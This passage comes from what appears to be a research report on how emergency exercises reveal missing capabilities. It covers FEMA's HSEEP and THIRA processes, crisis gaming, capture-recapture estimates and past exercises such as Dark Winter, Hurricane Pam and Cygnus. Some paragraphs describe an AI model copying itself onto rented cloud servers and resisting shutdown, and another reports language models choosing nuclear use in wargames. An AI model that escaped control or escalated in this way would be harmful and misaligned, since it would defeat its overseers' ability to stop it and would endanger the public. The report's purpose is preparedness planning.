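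| Absent capability | People recognise the need, but nobody has the authority, people, tools or procedure to meet it | Everyone agrees that a nursing home beside the rail yard might need evacuating, but no agency has vehicles for bed-bound residents or the job of finding them | Someone decides whose job it is |
| Unlisted capability | No plan, target or capability list has yet named the need | A leaking tanker turns out to have no driver and carries on along its programmed route, and nobody has considered how to stop it | Someone notices the need and names it |

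These categories describe what people know at a given moment, so a need can move from one to another. If a firefighter in the exercise asks who can stop the driverless tanker, and an evaluator writes the question down, the unlisted capability becomes an absent one. Central City might then find that the haulage company has an emergency line, and set a target of stopping any of its vehicles within two minutes. Evaluators can then time performance against that target.

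A capability gap is easier to close when another organisation already has the capability. The haulage company could stop its tanker all along, and Central City lacked only the telephone number and an agreement to use it. Most local gaps are like this. If a town has no stretcher vehicles but the next county does, a mutual aid agreement solves the problem. An emergency that is new to everyone is harder because no neighbour has the capability to lend.

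### The passages that let exercises create something new

The word "develop" in FEMA's definition of an exercise describes some of what seminars and workshops do. Seminar participants may set objectives for future capabilities, and a plan written in a workshop can later supply critical tasks. The plan an evaluator needs to compare performance with may therefore come from an earlier exercise. Read this way, the doctrine requires a plan before a test but not before the first exercise.

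Games go further by letting players evaluate what FEMA calls "existing and potential strategies", and a potential strategy may depend on resources that nobody owns. Central City could give one team an imaginary second hazardous-materials crew and see whether that team contains the spill sooner. If the extra crew makes little difference in the model, the city can avoid paying for one.

Even exercises meant for testing can reveal what is missing. FEMA expects operations-based exercises to identify resource gaps, as DHS did for exercises generally in 2007. When evaluators look for the root cause of a problem, FEMA suggests they ask whether the task needs other resources and how the organisation would obtain them. It also suggests they ask which decisions the task requires and who would make them. In the nursing home example, the second pair of questions would reveal that no agency is responsible,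 a problem that buying vehicles would not fix.

The city can then use the improvement plan to act on the answers. FEMA says improvement planning can prompt organisations to develop new plans and help them obtain training and equipment. It also asks people writing corrective actions what changes to organisational structures would improve performance. The city can therefore handle a finding that nobody is in charge through the normal improvement process, as long as someone accepts the corrective action.

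These passages appear in the introduction, the descriptions of exercise types and the chapters on evaluation and improvement, so they are too widespread to dismiss as loose wording. However, FEMA gives planners far more help with testing capabilities than with creating them. For a test, it supplies a formula for the target, a form for the evaluator and a sequence of questions for the analysis. For a workshop that creates a capability, it offers a short list of possible products and advice on running the meeting.

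A planning team can work around this by writing objectives before any plan exists, because FEMA tells evaluators of both discussion-based and operations-based exercises to compare performance with the exercise objectives. For example, the team might ask participants to agree by four o'clock on which official may order a driverless vehicle off the road, and an evaluator can then check whether they have agreed. HSEEP can therefore accommodate absent capabilities fairly easily. Unlisted capabilities are more difficult, because the team has to write its objectives before the exercise and cannot name a need that nobody has thought of.

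### Where FEMA looks for gaps

FEMA has a separate system for finding gaps, which jurisdictions normally use before planning exercises. Communities in certain grant programmes must complete a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) and Stakeholder Preparedness Review. FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide (CPG) 201* (third edition, 2020) has instructions for both.

FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* explains that in a THIRA, a community asks which threats and hazards could affect it, what impacts they would have and what capabilities it should have. In the Stakeholder Preparedness Review, the community compares its current capabilities with the targets it has set. It reports what it has lost, sustained or built over the past year, then sorts its gaps into planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises.

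In its THIRA, Central City might consider a freight derailment that ruptures tank cars at three places, and from this set its target of three sites in four hours. In the review, it would report that it can manage two, attribute the shortfall to a lack of equipment and say how it plans to close the gap.

The order of the THIRA questions is promising for new hazards. A community starts with what might happen rather than with its existing plans, so in principle it could identify a need that nobody has listed. The summary in *Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the review as relevant to all hazards. Nothing in these descriptions prevents a community from including an AI system beyond human control among its hazards.

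Standard forms make that kind of discovery less likely. FEMA uses the same wording for impacts and targets in every state, territory, tribe and participating urban area so that it can compare their answers. FEMA's *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* gives each target a row, with blanks for the numbers. For one target, the community chooses how many partner organisations it could accept credentials from and how quickly, but it does not write the target itself. The matrix also refers to a separate form for additional gaps, where officials can report a problem that the number does not capture, though still under a core capability that is already on the national list.

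Congress directed FEMA in 2018 to assess capability gaps across the country, and the agency responded with a national THIRA, according to WaterISAC's *Overview and Methodology for Completing 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification* (2019). The national assessment covers the most catastrophic threats and sets national targets for managing them, in the same standard language. The local system was still in use in 2025, when the State of Oregon collected information from counties, some cities, tribal partners and state agencies for that year's THIRA and review, according to its *2025 State Capability Assessment*.

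FEMA commissioned a study of how well the system finds gaps from a research centre that RAND operates for DHS. For *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues (2024) examined completed assessments and heard from 259 people in interviews and listening sessions. They concluded that neither the THIRA nor FEMA's separate assessment for hazard mitigation was designed to anticipate events that differ from historical conditions. They were thinking mainly of natural hazards in a changing climate. The past is at least a rough guide to those hazards, but it is a poorer guide to a kind of emergency that has hardly ever happened.

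The quality of the information varied too. FEMA staff told Barnosky and colleagues that many jurisdictions supply solid data, but a significant proportion guess at or even manipulate theirs. Although a survey of jurisdictions had suggested wide use of the THIRA in planning and exercises, state and local officials often said they used it only to secure grants. The workload may partly explain this. States in the sample spent an average of more than 2,000 hours a year on the two assessments combined, and some officials doubted the results were worth the effort.

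Local gaps can also disappear as information moves upwards. Barnosky and colleagues found little alignment between the gaps reported by states and those reported by their high-risk urban areas. FEMA's training page *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)* calls for the whole community to take part, partly to understand a hazard's cascading effects. In practice, government agencies were the most frequent participants. If Central City invites only its own departments, it will not hear from the haulage company that knows how to stop a driverless tanker.

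FEMA tells planners to base a scenario's threat on the THIRA or another risk assessment, so a community that omits a hazard from its THIRA is less likely to hold an exercise about it. Outsiders cannot easily check how many communities have omitted loss of control, because FEMA restricts the assessments to official use, although each jurisdiction may publish its own.

### The list that came from 15 scenarios

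The Target Capabilities List preceded the national capability list that communities use today. DHS published an edition in September 2007 that set out 37 capabilities the country should have for major emergencies. The HSEEP volume published in February 2007 had already told planners to use the list when designing exercises.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that DHS derived the list from 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Working from scenarios is a reasonable way to find unlisted needs, because planners have to ask what each disaster would require before they look at what they have. But it reveals only the needs that the chosen scenarios contain. The paper argues that the choice of scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

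The size of that skew is harder to judge because a bombing and an earthquake both require trauma surgery, search teams and shelter, so a list based on attacks can still serve a town on a fault line. The count of 12 out of 15 shows how much the fears of the time can shape a national list, but not how many entries a more balanced set of scenarios would have added or removed. DHS was already loosening the connection to terrorism in its exercise guidance, and the February 2007 volume removed references to a requirement for terrorism-related scenarios.

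The core capabilities in the National Preparedness Goal later took the list's place. By April 2012, when FEMA published the first edition of its guide to the THIRA, it was asking communities to identify their own threats and set a target for each core capability, as FEMA recounts in the current guide. This made the numbers local, but the headings still came from Washington. (Mengesha and colleagues write of the Target Capabilities List as if it were still in operation, which understates how much the system has changed.)

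### Can general capabilities meet a new hazard?

Planners do not need to foresee every hazard if the same capabilities serve most of them. This all-hazards argument is the best defence of a system that starts from an existing list. FEMA defines capabilities-based planning as building capabilities "suitable for a wide range of threats and hazards" within a limited budget. A city cannot afford a separate organisation for every possible disaster, but it can afford one warning system, which residents would need in either a chlorine leak or a dam burst.

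The argument also applies to unfamiliar causes. If an AI system disabled Central City's water supply, residents would need bottled water, hospitals would need priority and someone would have to coordinate deliveries. None of these tasks would require understanding the software. Giuliani made a similar argument about New York's exercises.

Mengesha and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They argue that capabilities designed for one scenario rarely generalise well, citing British pandemic planning as an example. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. An all-hazards planner can use this case to argue against specialised preparation, but general preparation also has limits, because a country may have hospitals, laboratories and a public health service and still be unready for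 one unfamiliar feature of a disease.

The main weakness of the all-hazards argument is that it works better for the consequences of an emergency than for its source. A hurricane ends on its own, but responders have to stop a chemical leak, which requires protective suits, specialist training and permission to enter the site. An AI system that keeps operating against its developer's wishes is more like the leak. Sheltering and feeding people would help with the harm it caused, but the harm might continue until someone shut the system down.

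Mengesha and colleagues ask what would happen if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Governments would need to know who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers could force a shutdown. General capabilities would help with parts of the response, such as bringing agencies together and informing the public, but would not by themselves give any official the power to make a cloud company shut down a customer's machines. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues tentatively judged existing institutions less able to handle loss of control than biological or cyber emergencies involving AI.

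Defenders of all-hazards planning could argue, perhaps rightly, that shutting down a rogue system belongs under cybersecurity, which is already a core capability. But the cybersecurity target in the *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* concerns how often the appropriate authorities review and update their cyber incident documents. A city could review them every six months and meet its target in full without having anyone who can disconnect a computer.

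## How can a discussion reveal a missing capability, and when does it fail?

Players find missing capabilities by running into a need, asking for something to meet it, and learning that no one can supply it. If no player tries to have a computer disconnected, for example, the exercise won't reveal that nobody can disconnect one. Whether players discover a gap this way depends on the scenario, the people in the room, and the facilitator's persistence.

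### From a scenario to a recorded gap

In Central City's invented game, the gas reached the nearest apartment block at minute 11. Suppose the city now holds a tabletop exercise about the same spill, and the facilitator asks about that building.

1. The scenario creates a need. The building's ventilation draws in outside air, so residents who obey the advice to stay indoors will breathe the gas anyway.
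2. A player proposes an action. A health official says that somebody should switch the ventilation off.
3. The facilitator asks who would do it, under what authority, with what tool and by when. The fire captain offers his crew, but he is not sure he can order a shutdown in a building that is not on fire. The controls are in a locked plant room, and the manager takes the key home at six.
4. The evaluator writes down what nobody could answer: at night, no one has the key or clear authority to shut off the ventilation before minute 11.

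Each question in the third step can expose a different fault, which needs a different remedy. A captain who lacks authority may need a new ordinance, while a crew that cannot open the door may need a locksmith. If the captain had said that his crew could do the job in 20 minutes, the city would have a performance gap rather than a missing capability.

CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) covers most of this procedure. Evaluators note who made each decision, how and why, whether the players identified a solution, who is responsible for it, and when that person will complete it. Authority is not a separate item on the list, so the facilitator has to remember to ask about it. CISA also tells evaluators not to prompt players. If a player says "somebody should switch it off" and the facilitator moves on, the evaluator cannot step in, and her notes will show a sensible decision that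 nobody could have carried out.

Another obstacle is a guideline in HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020), the template for the booklet that players receive. The guideline ranks identifying issues below suggesting improvements and asks players to focus on solving problems. This is useful advice for a group that would otherwise spend the session complaining. But when the hazard is unfamiliar, players who hurry towards a solution may recommend a remote switch before anyone has found out that the problem is a key. The template also invites players to raise critical "requirements, or questions", so a facilitator can stay on an unanswered question without breaking any rule.

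### What players do differently in a game

According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, players in an advanced tabletop refer to established authorities, plans and procedures for guidance. The discussion is largely about how the plan applies, and it exposes a gap when players reach a need the plan doesn't cover. If the plan covers a need badly but plausibly, the players may follow it without noticing the problem.

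In a game, players make decisions and then have to deal with the consequences. One Central City team told everyone within two miles to stay indoors. An hour later the air was clear, and the team had to tell thousands of people that they could open their windows. The city had templates for warnings but none for an all-clear. A team that had warned a single street could have sent an officer to knock on doors. The first team needed a mass all-clear because of its own decision, and a tabletop facilitator would have raised that need only if he had already thought of it.

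Researchers were using games to look for needs long before HSEEP. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes crisis games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that aimed among other things to "infer military requirements". In RAND's most open format, described in *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985), two teams receive a written scenario and a "fact book" of the organisations and equipment they control. They write their moves in ordinary prose, and a control group decides what follows and sets the next problem. Because the teams do not choose from a menu, they can ask for something the designers never provided. Jones reports that organisers had used the format to look for weak assumptions in military contingency plans, and for the legal and political problems of building a hazardous plant in a city.

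Emergency managers seldom use games like these. Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, reports that FEMA offers little on gaming beyond the short description in the HSEEP manual, and that much of the profession has not adopted gaming. Emergency managers therefore look for missing capabilities mostly in tabletops, where the agenda is based more on existing plans.

### Schelling's list

The best-known argument for games over solitary analysis comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Jones credits him with developing free-form gaming at RAND in the mid-1950s. In 1964 Schelling, Jones and Robert Levine circulated drafts inside RAND about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine thought the issues were still relevant and republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991).

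In a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020), Schelling first described the ordinary attractions of games. They hold people's attention and let players try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously. A player cast as a foreign leader can also criticise his own government with little risk. Schelling wrote that none of this explains why careful analysis could not reach the same insights. His explanation was what he called an impossibility theorem, which holds that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him".

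It is almost trivially true that a person can't list the things that would never occur to him, since anything he wrote down would have occurred to him. It matters because an analyst who works through both sides of a crisis alone can give the opponent only the moves he can imagine himself, while in a game another person chooses those moves.

A game can therefore show a player needs he would not have thought of himself, but some needs would not occur to anyone in the group. Playing together does not produce a list of those needs, but it can put players in situations that none of them designed. The team with no all-clear template could not have named that need in the morning, but by the afternoon it was obvious. The players still had to recognise it, which was easy with a missing message but would be much harder with a fault in a telephone network.

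Schelling's theorem does not support his further claim that games produce insights which analysis, reflection and discussion cannot, because a colleague in an ordinary meeting can also mention something that would never have occurred to you. The *Conversable Economist* post takes the remark as a defence of structured economic models, because building one makes an analyst write down assumptions and follow them through. If that is right, some of the benefit comes from structure, which an analyst can get without players. An analyst working alone with a good model still lacks someone who knows different things.

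### Players who claim too much, or too little

In a discussion, players can claim a capability they lack, and nothing in the exercise will show otherwise. Central City's first tabletop, for example, did not reveal that the duty officer's password had expired.

HSEEP's template tells players that they may use "only existing assets". Secure Community Network's *What to Expect Guide* (2024), a tabletop template from a security organisation, has a similar instruction but also asks players to identify the resources they would need. The instruction stops players from inventing assets, but it doesn't stop them from relying on assets they mistakenly believe they have.

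A discussion can also hide a gap. An official who knows that the city has no stretcher vehicles may decide to leave bed-bound nursing home residents where they are. This complies with the instruction, and the evaluator records a decision to shelter in place. The missing vehicles never come up because the official ruled them out before he spoke. A facilitator can uncover the gap by asking what he would have done with any resource he wanted. His answer goes into the notes as a need, marked as something the city does not have.

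The easiest remedy for overconfident claims is to ask for details. The facilitator can ask who has the key, what that person's phone number is, and when anyone last used the plant room controls. Someone can call the key holder during the coffee break. If nobody checks, the after-action report should say that the capability was claimed but not checked.

Players also make the opposite mistake and report a gap that another organisation can already fill, as with Central City's driverless tanker. The city should check with other organisations before it buys equipment.

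### Who is in the room

Jones calls knowledgeable players the "sine qua non" of a useful study game. Without them, he writes, it is a training game at best and useless at worst. Getting them depends partly on their schedules. In *Exploring the relationship between shared identity and interoperability*, Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2024) ran two discussion exercises with each of six groups of British emergency commanders, 24 people in all. One scenario was a shooting at a restaurant, with several people injured and conflicting reports of where the gunman was. Four of the six groups had no one from the ambulance service, and another had no police officer.

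Davidson and colleagues were studying how a sense of shared identity relates to joint working, not looking for gaps in capability. Who attended depended on availability and duties, which was acceptable for their purpose. But a city that wanted to know how it would treat and move the wounded would have learned much less from the groups without ambulance staff.

Mixing professions revealed a difference in terminology that a group made up only of fire officers would have been unlikely to notice. In one group, a fire commander suggested a "quick and dirty silver meeting" (silver is the British term for the tactical level of command). The police commander replied that some matters could be settled outside a silver meeting. The fire commander then realised that they understood the term differently, since he would count a quick chat over a car bonnet as a silver meeting.

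A simple calculation shows how much this variety can matter. Suppose that 20 players each have a 5% chance of noticing a particular gap, and that one player's chance does not depend on another's. Each has a 95% chance of missing it, so the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

That is a good chance for a group of 20 people who are each almost certain to miss it, but it assumes that they notice things independently. If all 20 took the same course and read the same plan, so that they notice or miss the same things, the chance is 5%, as if one person had come. If they come from four departments, and colleagues within each department always notice or miss the same things, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

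The same arithmetic helps decide whom to invite. Adding ten players like the first 20, with equally independent chances, would raise the chance that someone spots the problem from 64% to 79%. Adding one ventilation engineer instead, with an even chance of spotting it, would raise it to 82%. If half of those who notice a gap keep it to themselves, the original 64% falls to about 40%, which is a strong practical reason for FEMA's no-fault rule.

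All these percentages are invented, and a planner cannot measure the real ones. She may also not realize that an engineer is relevant. Keeping a list of every factual question the players could not answer, and taking it afterwards to people who might know, can help. Under HSEEP's template, observers may also ask relevant questions and offer expertise, so the city can invite an engineer as an observer rather than a player.

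There is little evidence on how best to choose participants. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies and found recurring concerns about participant selection, scenarios and facilitators. Ten of the studies evaluated a single exercise, and many of the lessons were its designers' own reflections. The advice is sensible, but hardly anyone has tested it by running the same exercise with different participants.

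### The scenario writer and the referee

Even well-chosen players usually respond only to what the scenario presents. Under HSEEP's template, they are expected to assume that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented. Without these assumptions, an exercise can turn into an argument about whether a tanker would come through town at two in the morning. But they also discourage a rail yard supervisor from pointing out that he knows the real accident would look quite different. He should have a chance to say so after play ends.

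The template also calls for the planning team to structure its questions so that evaluators can collect data on the capability targets and critical tasks in their guides. Such questions will tend to return to what the guides already list. The template describes the questions as suggestions, though, so a facilitator can leave them when a player says something unexpected.

In *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, Riecker advises designers to anticipate how players may respond and to reduce ambiguity about the objectives and rules. That advice is right for a test of an existing procedure. But in an exercise meant to discover something, the most valuable move of the day may be one nobody anticipated, and a controller who uses a contingency inject to steer players back to the script could cut it short.

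Changing the scenario and playing it again can reduce the writer's influence on the discussion. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a game at RAND so that they could change key variables and rerun it. If Central City moved its spill to a Tuesday afternoon, the children from the apartment block would be at school, and someone would have to decide whether their parents could collect them. But the same writer will probably choose variations that resemble the original, so asking the haulage company to write the second scenario would reduce that influence more.

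In an open game, the referee has similar power over results. Jones says that outcomes in free-form games depend on the control group's judgement, and that the format is "peculiarly reflective" of its designer's point of view. RAND's history supports this. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games that RAND's mathematics and social science divisions created in the 1950s to study nuclear weapons. The mathematicians were quick to launch the weapons, while the social scientists held back. The difference must be due in large part to who designed and played the games.

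Fixed rules make a referee's rulings more consistent, but someone has to write the rules, and they can be too rigid. War Room (2026), from the US Army War College, describes teaching games where such rules dominate the lesson and make the scenario unrealistic. During the 2026 academic year, a few seminars there tried simpler exercises that used large language models to speed up the rulings. Faster rulings are useful in a classroom, but they can still be wrong about what works.

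How much this matters depends on the finding. A referee's opinion can't change whether anyone has the key to the plant room at night. But the referee or the gas model determines whether switching off the ventilation protects the residents in the game. An after-action report should keep these two claims separate. To check the second, the city could ask another referee to rule on the same move without knowing the first ruling. If the referees disagree, the city should consult a gas expert before adding a new capability.

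### Proposals that nobody has tested

Suppose the players recommend a remote switch for the ventilation and the referee lets it work. Nobody has checked whether the building's old controls will accept one. The switch might also turn off the fans that clear smoke from the stairs. The players have established that they want the switch and roughly why, but they don't know whether an engineer can build it.

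Jones advises against using free-form games to try out alternative staff procedures, because the games cannot adequately represent the many staff and systems that operate at once in a real crisis. He thinks free-form games are better at revealing the substance of a problem.

An untested proposal can still be useful if the evaluator records the need behind it. For a proposed remote switch, the evaluator could write "Stop the ventilation within 11 minutes, at night, without the building manager." An engineer is then free to suggest something better, possibly a second key, whereas writing "Install a remote switch" would commit the city to one design.

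### How much one game can prove

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) divide analytical games into exploratory games, which examine a new problem, and games that researchers run many times to draw inferences. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement. When people play only once or twice, the reasons for their decisions matter as much as the decisions, so the debrief is essential.

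Panda and Reddie were responding to experiments in which language models played out nuclear crises. In one, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. They argue that such results provide data about the models but little evidence of how people would behave.

A later essay in War on the Rocks disagreed about whether players have to be human and described a small experiment with AI players. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. They avoided war when each side set its own agenda, and again after the experimenters gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the experimenters told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. The experimenters suspect that a game's objectives matter more than the models' dispositions, but they ran each version only a few times and concede they cannot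 separate the two explanations.

More broadly, they want analytic games to resemble scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical analysis. Most of the self-described analytic games they had reviewed had too few controls or did not adequately account for error and bias.

Much of this criticism need not undermine a search for missing capabilities, because people can check its findings outside the game. If a player asks who has the key and nobody knows, the city can call the building manager the next morning. It doesn't need to repeat the game a hundred times, as it would to claim that most cities would fail to stop the ventilation in time or that a second crew halves the damage. A single game is also poor evidence that nothing else is missing, since a different player might have asked a different question.

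Jones notes that the results of repeated games cannot be compared mechanically, because returning players have learned from earlier games and new players bring different approaches. He still thinks it is useful to see which proposed measures "survive" across several games. If three separate groups all ask for a way to stop the ventilation, the city can be more confident that the request does not just reflect one official's personal preoccupation.

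AI players would make it easy to repeat a discussion many times, but the *War on the Rocks* essay warns that repeating a biased measurement can give a precise, wrong answer. Every copy of a model has the same biases, so 20 copies looking for gaps may be little more useful than one. Using several different models could help if someone also checks their answers against outside evidence.

### Estimating what nobody found

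Two exercises with separate groups allow a rough estimate of how many gaps both groups missed. Suppose two groups in Central City play the same scenario. The first finds 12 gaps and the second finds 10, with 6 found by both. Together they find 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different gaps.

The second group found 6 of the first group's 12, which is half. If those 12 are a fair sample of all the gaps, the second group probably found about half of the total. It found 10, so the total should be about 20:

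12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

That leaves 20 − 16 = 4 gaps that nobody has seen. Biologists devised this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks.

The calculation assumes that the groups search independently and that every gap is equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds when the groups share blind spots. Suppose the city has ten more gaps that only a telephone engineer would recognise, and neither group includes a telephone engineer. The true total is now 30, with 14 unseen. The groups still find 12 and 10 with 6 in common, so the formula still gives 20.

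The estimate is also too low when both groups are steered toward the same gaps. If the city had 40 gaps, two independent groups that found 12 and 10 would have about 3 in common (12 × 10 ÷ 40). But if the same facilitator asked both groups the same leading questions, they might have 6 in common. The estimate would then be 20 gaps (12 × 10 ÷ 6), half the true number, and the city would think it had missed 4 gaps when it had missed 24.

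Someone also has to decide which findings match. "The press officer has no deputy" and "nobody can approve an alert at night" may be one gap or two. This decision affects the estimate, which rises to 24 with 5 matches instead of 6 and drops to 17 with 7.

Software engineers have more experience with capture-recapture than emergency planners do. Several inspectors read the same document separately and list the defects they find. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects they all missed. Researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992 (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*).

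The results should make exercise planners cautious. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software work does not fully meet its assumptions. Their proposed correction, based partly on past experience, improved the estimate in their experiment. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that the underestimation was substantial and that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. If each game counts as one inspector, Central City has two, which is too few by that standard.

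The estimates are hard to check even for software. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, observed that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number. Researchers can make this comparison by using a document whose defects they already know, but nobody has a complete list of what a city would need in an emergency that has never happened.

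When the two groups have similar training, the estimate of 20 is probably best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to hold another game, but the city shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low. Groups with very different specialisms can make the estimate too high, because each finds gaps in its own field and fewer gaps are found by both. If Central City can hold a third game, it should invite engineers, hauliers and building managers. Suppose they find eight gaps, only two of which were among the 16 already recorded. The city would then have 22 confirmed gaps, two more than the estimate.

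## Which missing capabilities did earlier exercises find, and were they built?

Nobody can list in advance everything a new kind of emergency will require, but a real disaster later reveals some of it. Hurricane Katrina and Covid-19 did this for four exercises held in the years before them. A fifth exercise, Dark Winter, is probably the best known, but the smallpox attack it simulated never happened.

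These five cases are a poor guide to how often exercises lead to improvements. Journalists and legislators look for old after-action reports when a response has failed, and they have little reason to look for a report if the gaps it identified were closed. They also tend to quote only the findings that the disaster confirmed.

### Gaps that officials already knew about

On 22 and 23 June 2001, senior figures met at Andrews Air Force Base to act as the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox outbreak. According to *Dark Winter*, a page by the Center for Health Security, one of the organisers, four institutions hosted this "war game", and the disease reached 25 states and 15 other countries in 13 simulated days. The players worked at a conference table, so under HSEEP it would be a discussion-based game, although the first HSEEP volume did not appear until the following year.

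The Vindicator's *Dark Winter* describes how the simulated smallpox attack began. Doctors confirmed 24 cases in Oklahoma City, and the president ordered faster vaccine production, but supplies still ran short. State and federal officials then quarrelled over access to vaccine and over measures such as isolation. Frank Keating, speaking for the governors, refused to let their states become "leper colonies". The quotation comes from CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, which summarises the lessons O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) drew in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*.

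The exercise's writers probably expected both problems. Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, describes Dark Winter as a teaching tool that advocates of biodefence developed to convince officials that the threat was serious. A game with that purpose is better evidence of what its writers believed than of what its players discovered. It can also miss problems the writers weren't thinking about. Barrett points out that the writers based key assumptions on Yugoslavia's 1972 smallpox epidemic but largely ignored how the social marginalisation of Kosovan Albanians and their relative lack of public health services had made it worse. Players could therefore learn that the country needed more vaccine without considering who would deliver it to people with no clinic.

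The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, not Dark Winter alone, seem to have prompted the smallpox preparations that followed the exercise. Sam Nunn, a former senator who took part, told a House hearing in July 2001 that the country's lack of preparation was a real emergency. But according to Pitt Med, relatively few people heard about the game at first, and most of those who did were not terribly alarmed. After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing while Lower Manhattan was still smouldering.

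The government bought vaccine, and in December 2002 the president announced a smallpox vaccination programme. Rose, in *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?*, links the announcement to persistent advocacy and a growing consensus about biological threats. Dark Winter may have helped the advocates by giving officials a vivid picture of what to fear. Nobody can say how much vaccine the government would have bought if only the game or only the attacks had happened.

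The Hurricane Pam exercise also dealt with a known problem. Officials began seeking federal money for a hurricane plan in 1999 because they already understood that a catastrophic storm in New Orleans would overwhelm state and local agencies. FEMA provided the money in 2004. That July, officials from 50 parish, state, federal and volunteer organisations met in Baton Rouge for five days, according to FEMA's press release *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004). The simulated storm sent water over the levees and destroyed at least 500,000 buildings.

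Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) calls the event a tabletop exercise. Beriwal (2006), whose company was the prime contractor, calls it planning workshops in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*. Her term is better, both because she knew the work and because the participants were trying to build a capability rather than test one. They produced an action plan that included opening 1,000 shelters. Fontenot (2006), Louisiana's former planning chief, told senators in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* that with this event the state "began the process" of preparing for such a hurricane.

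The states had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that, according to Senator Susan Collins, FEMA had reduced the funding. Because of the cut, the states chose a milder storm and did not plan an evacuation. More than a million residents left the area in the scenario, but the players did not have to work out how to move them.

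A follow-up session was delayed until July 2005, a month before Katrina. Collins said that nobody had produced any more planning documents by the time they were needed. The hurricane killed more than 1,500 people. Tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast went without basic essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

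Pam may have been useful despite these figures. According to Government Executive, state and local officials argued that responders had used ideas from the exercise and that this had limited the damage. That is plausible, but the officials had an obvious interest in believing it, and we cannot know how much damage Katrina would have done without the exercise.

### What an influenza exercise left out

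British health officials held two exercises in 2016, eight months apart and on different diseases. The first, Exercise Alice, followed an outbreak in South Korea of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. Davies (2016), England's Chief Medical Officer, invited officials to the one-day tabletop in Westminster on 15 February. Participants came from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) lists finding "possible gaps in the planning" as one of the exercise's purposes.

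According to Felix's *Pandemic preparedness UK government ignored exercise action points*, the scenario grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 contacts, people the patients might have infected. The players had to consider how to find these contacts and what to do with them. The London Economic reports that the players recommended 12 actions for the government. One was a plan that would examine the evidence on quarantine and self-isolation and recommend a workable approach. Others concerned stocks of protective equipment and a live, web-based tool for tracing contacts.

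Exercise Cygnus was far larger, involving more than 950 people from 18 to 20 October. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) calls it a command post exercise, roughly what FEMA would call a functional exercise. Preparations began in 2014 and stopped during the Ebola response. They resumed in December 2015 and included a national tabletop called Exercise Cygnet, according to a report on Cygnus that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released. Pegg (2020), in *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?*, says that players had to imagine influenza infecting up to half the population and causing up to 400,000 excess deaths.

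Many people were already ill in the Exercise Cygnus scenario, so the players' main problem was coping with demand. The objectives in the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Exercise Cygnus 18-20 October 2016 Lessons Learned Report* (2016) include social care, prisons and the handling of excess deaths in the community. Consistent with these objectives, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* lists the ability to expand services to meet demand as one of four main lessons. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* relays a newspaper report that Cygnus had revealed shortages of protective equipment, mortuary space and critical care beds.

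Much of this was also relevant to Covid-19, as a defender of all-hazards planning would expect. But nobody had asked Cygnus's players how to stop the disease from spreading. A government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) says that Cygnus was not designed to consider other pandemics or "to identify what action could be taken to prevent widespread transmission".

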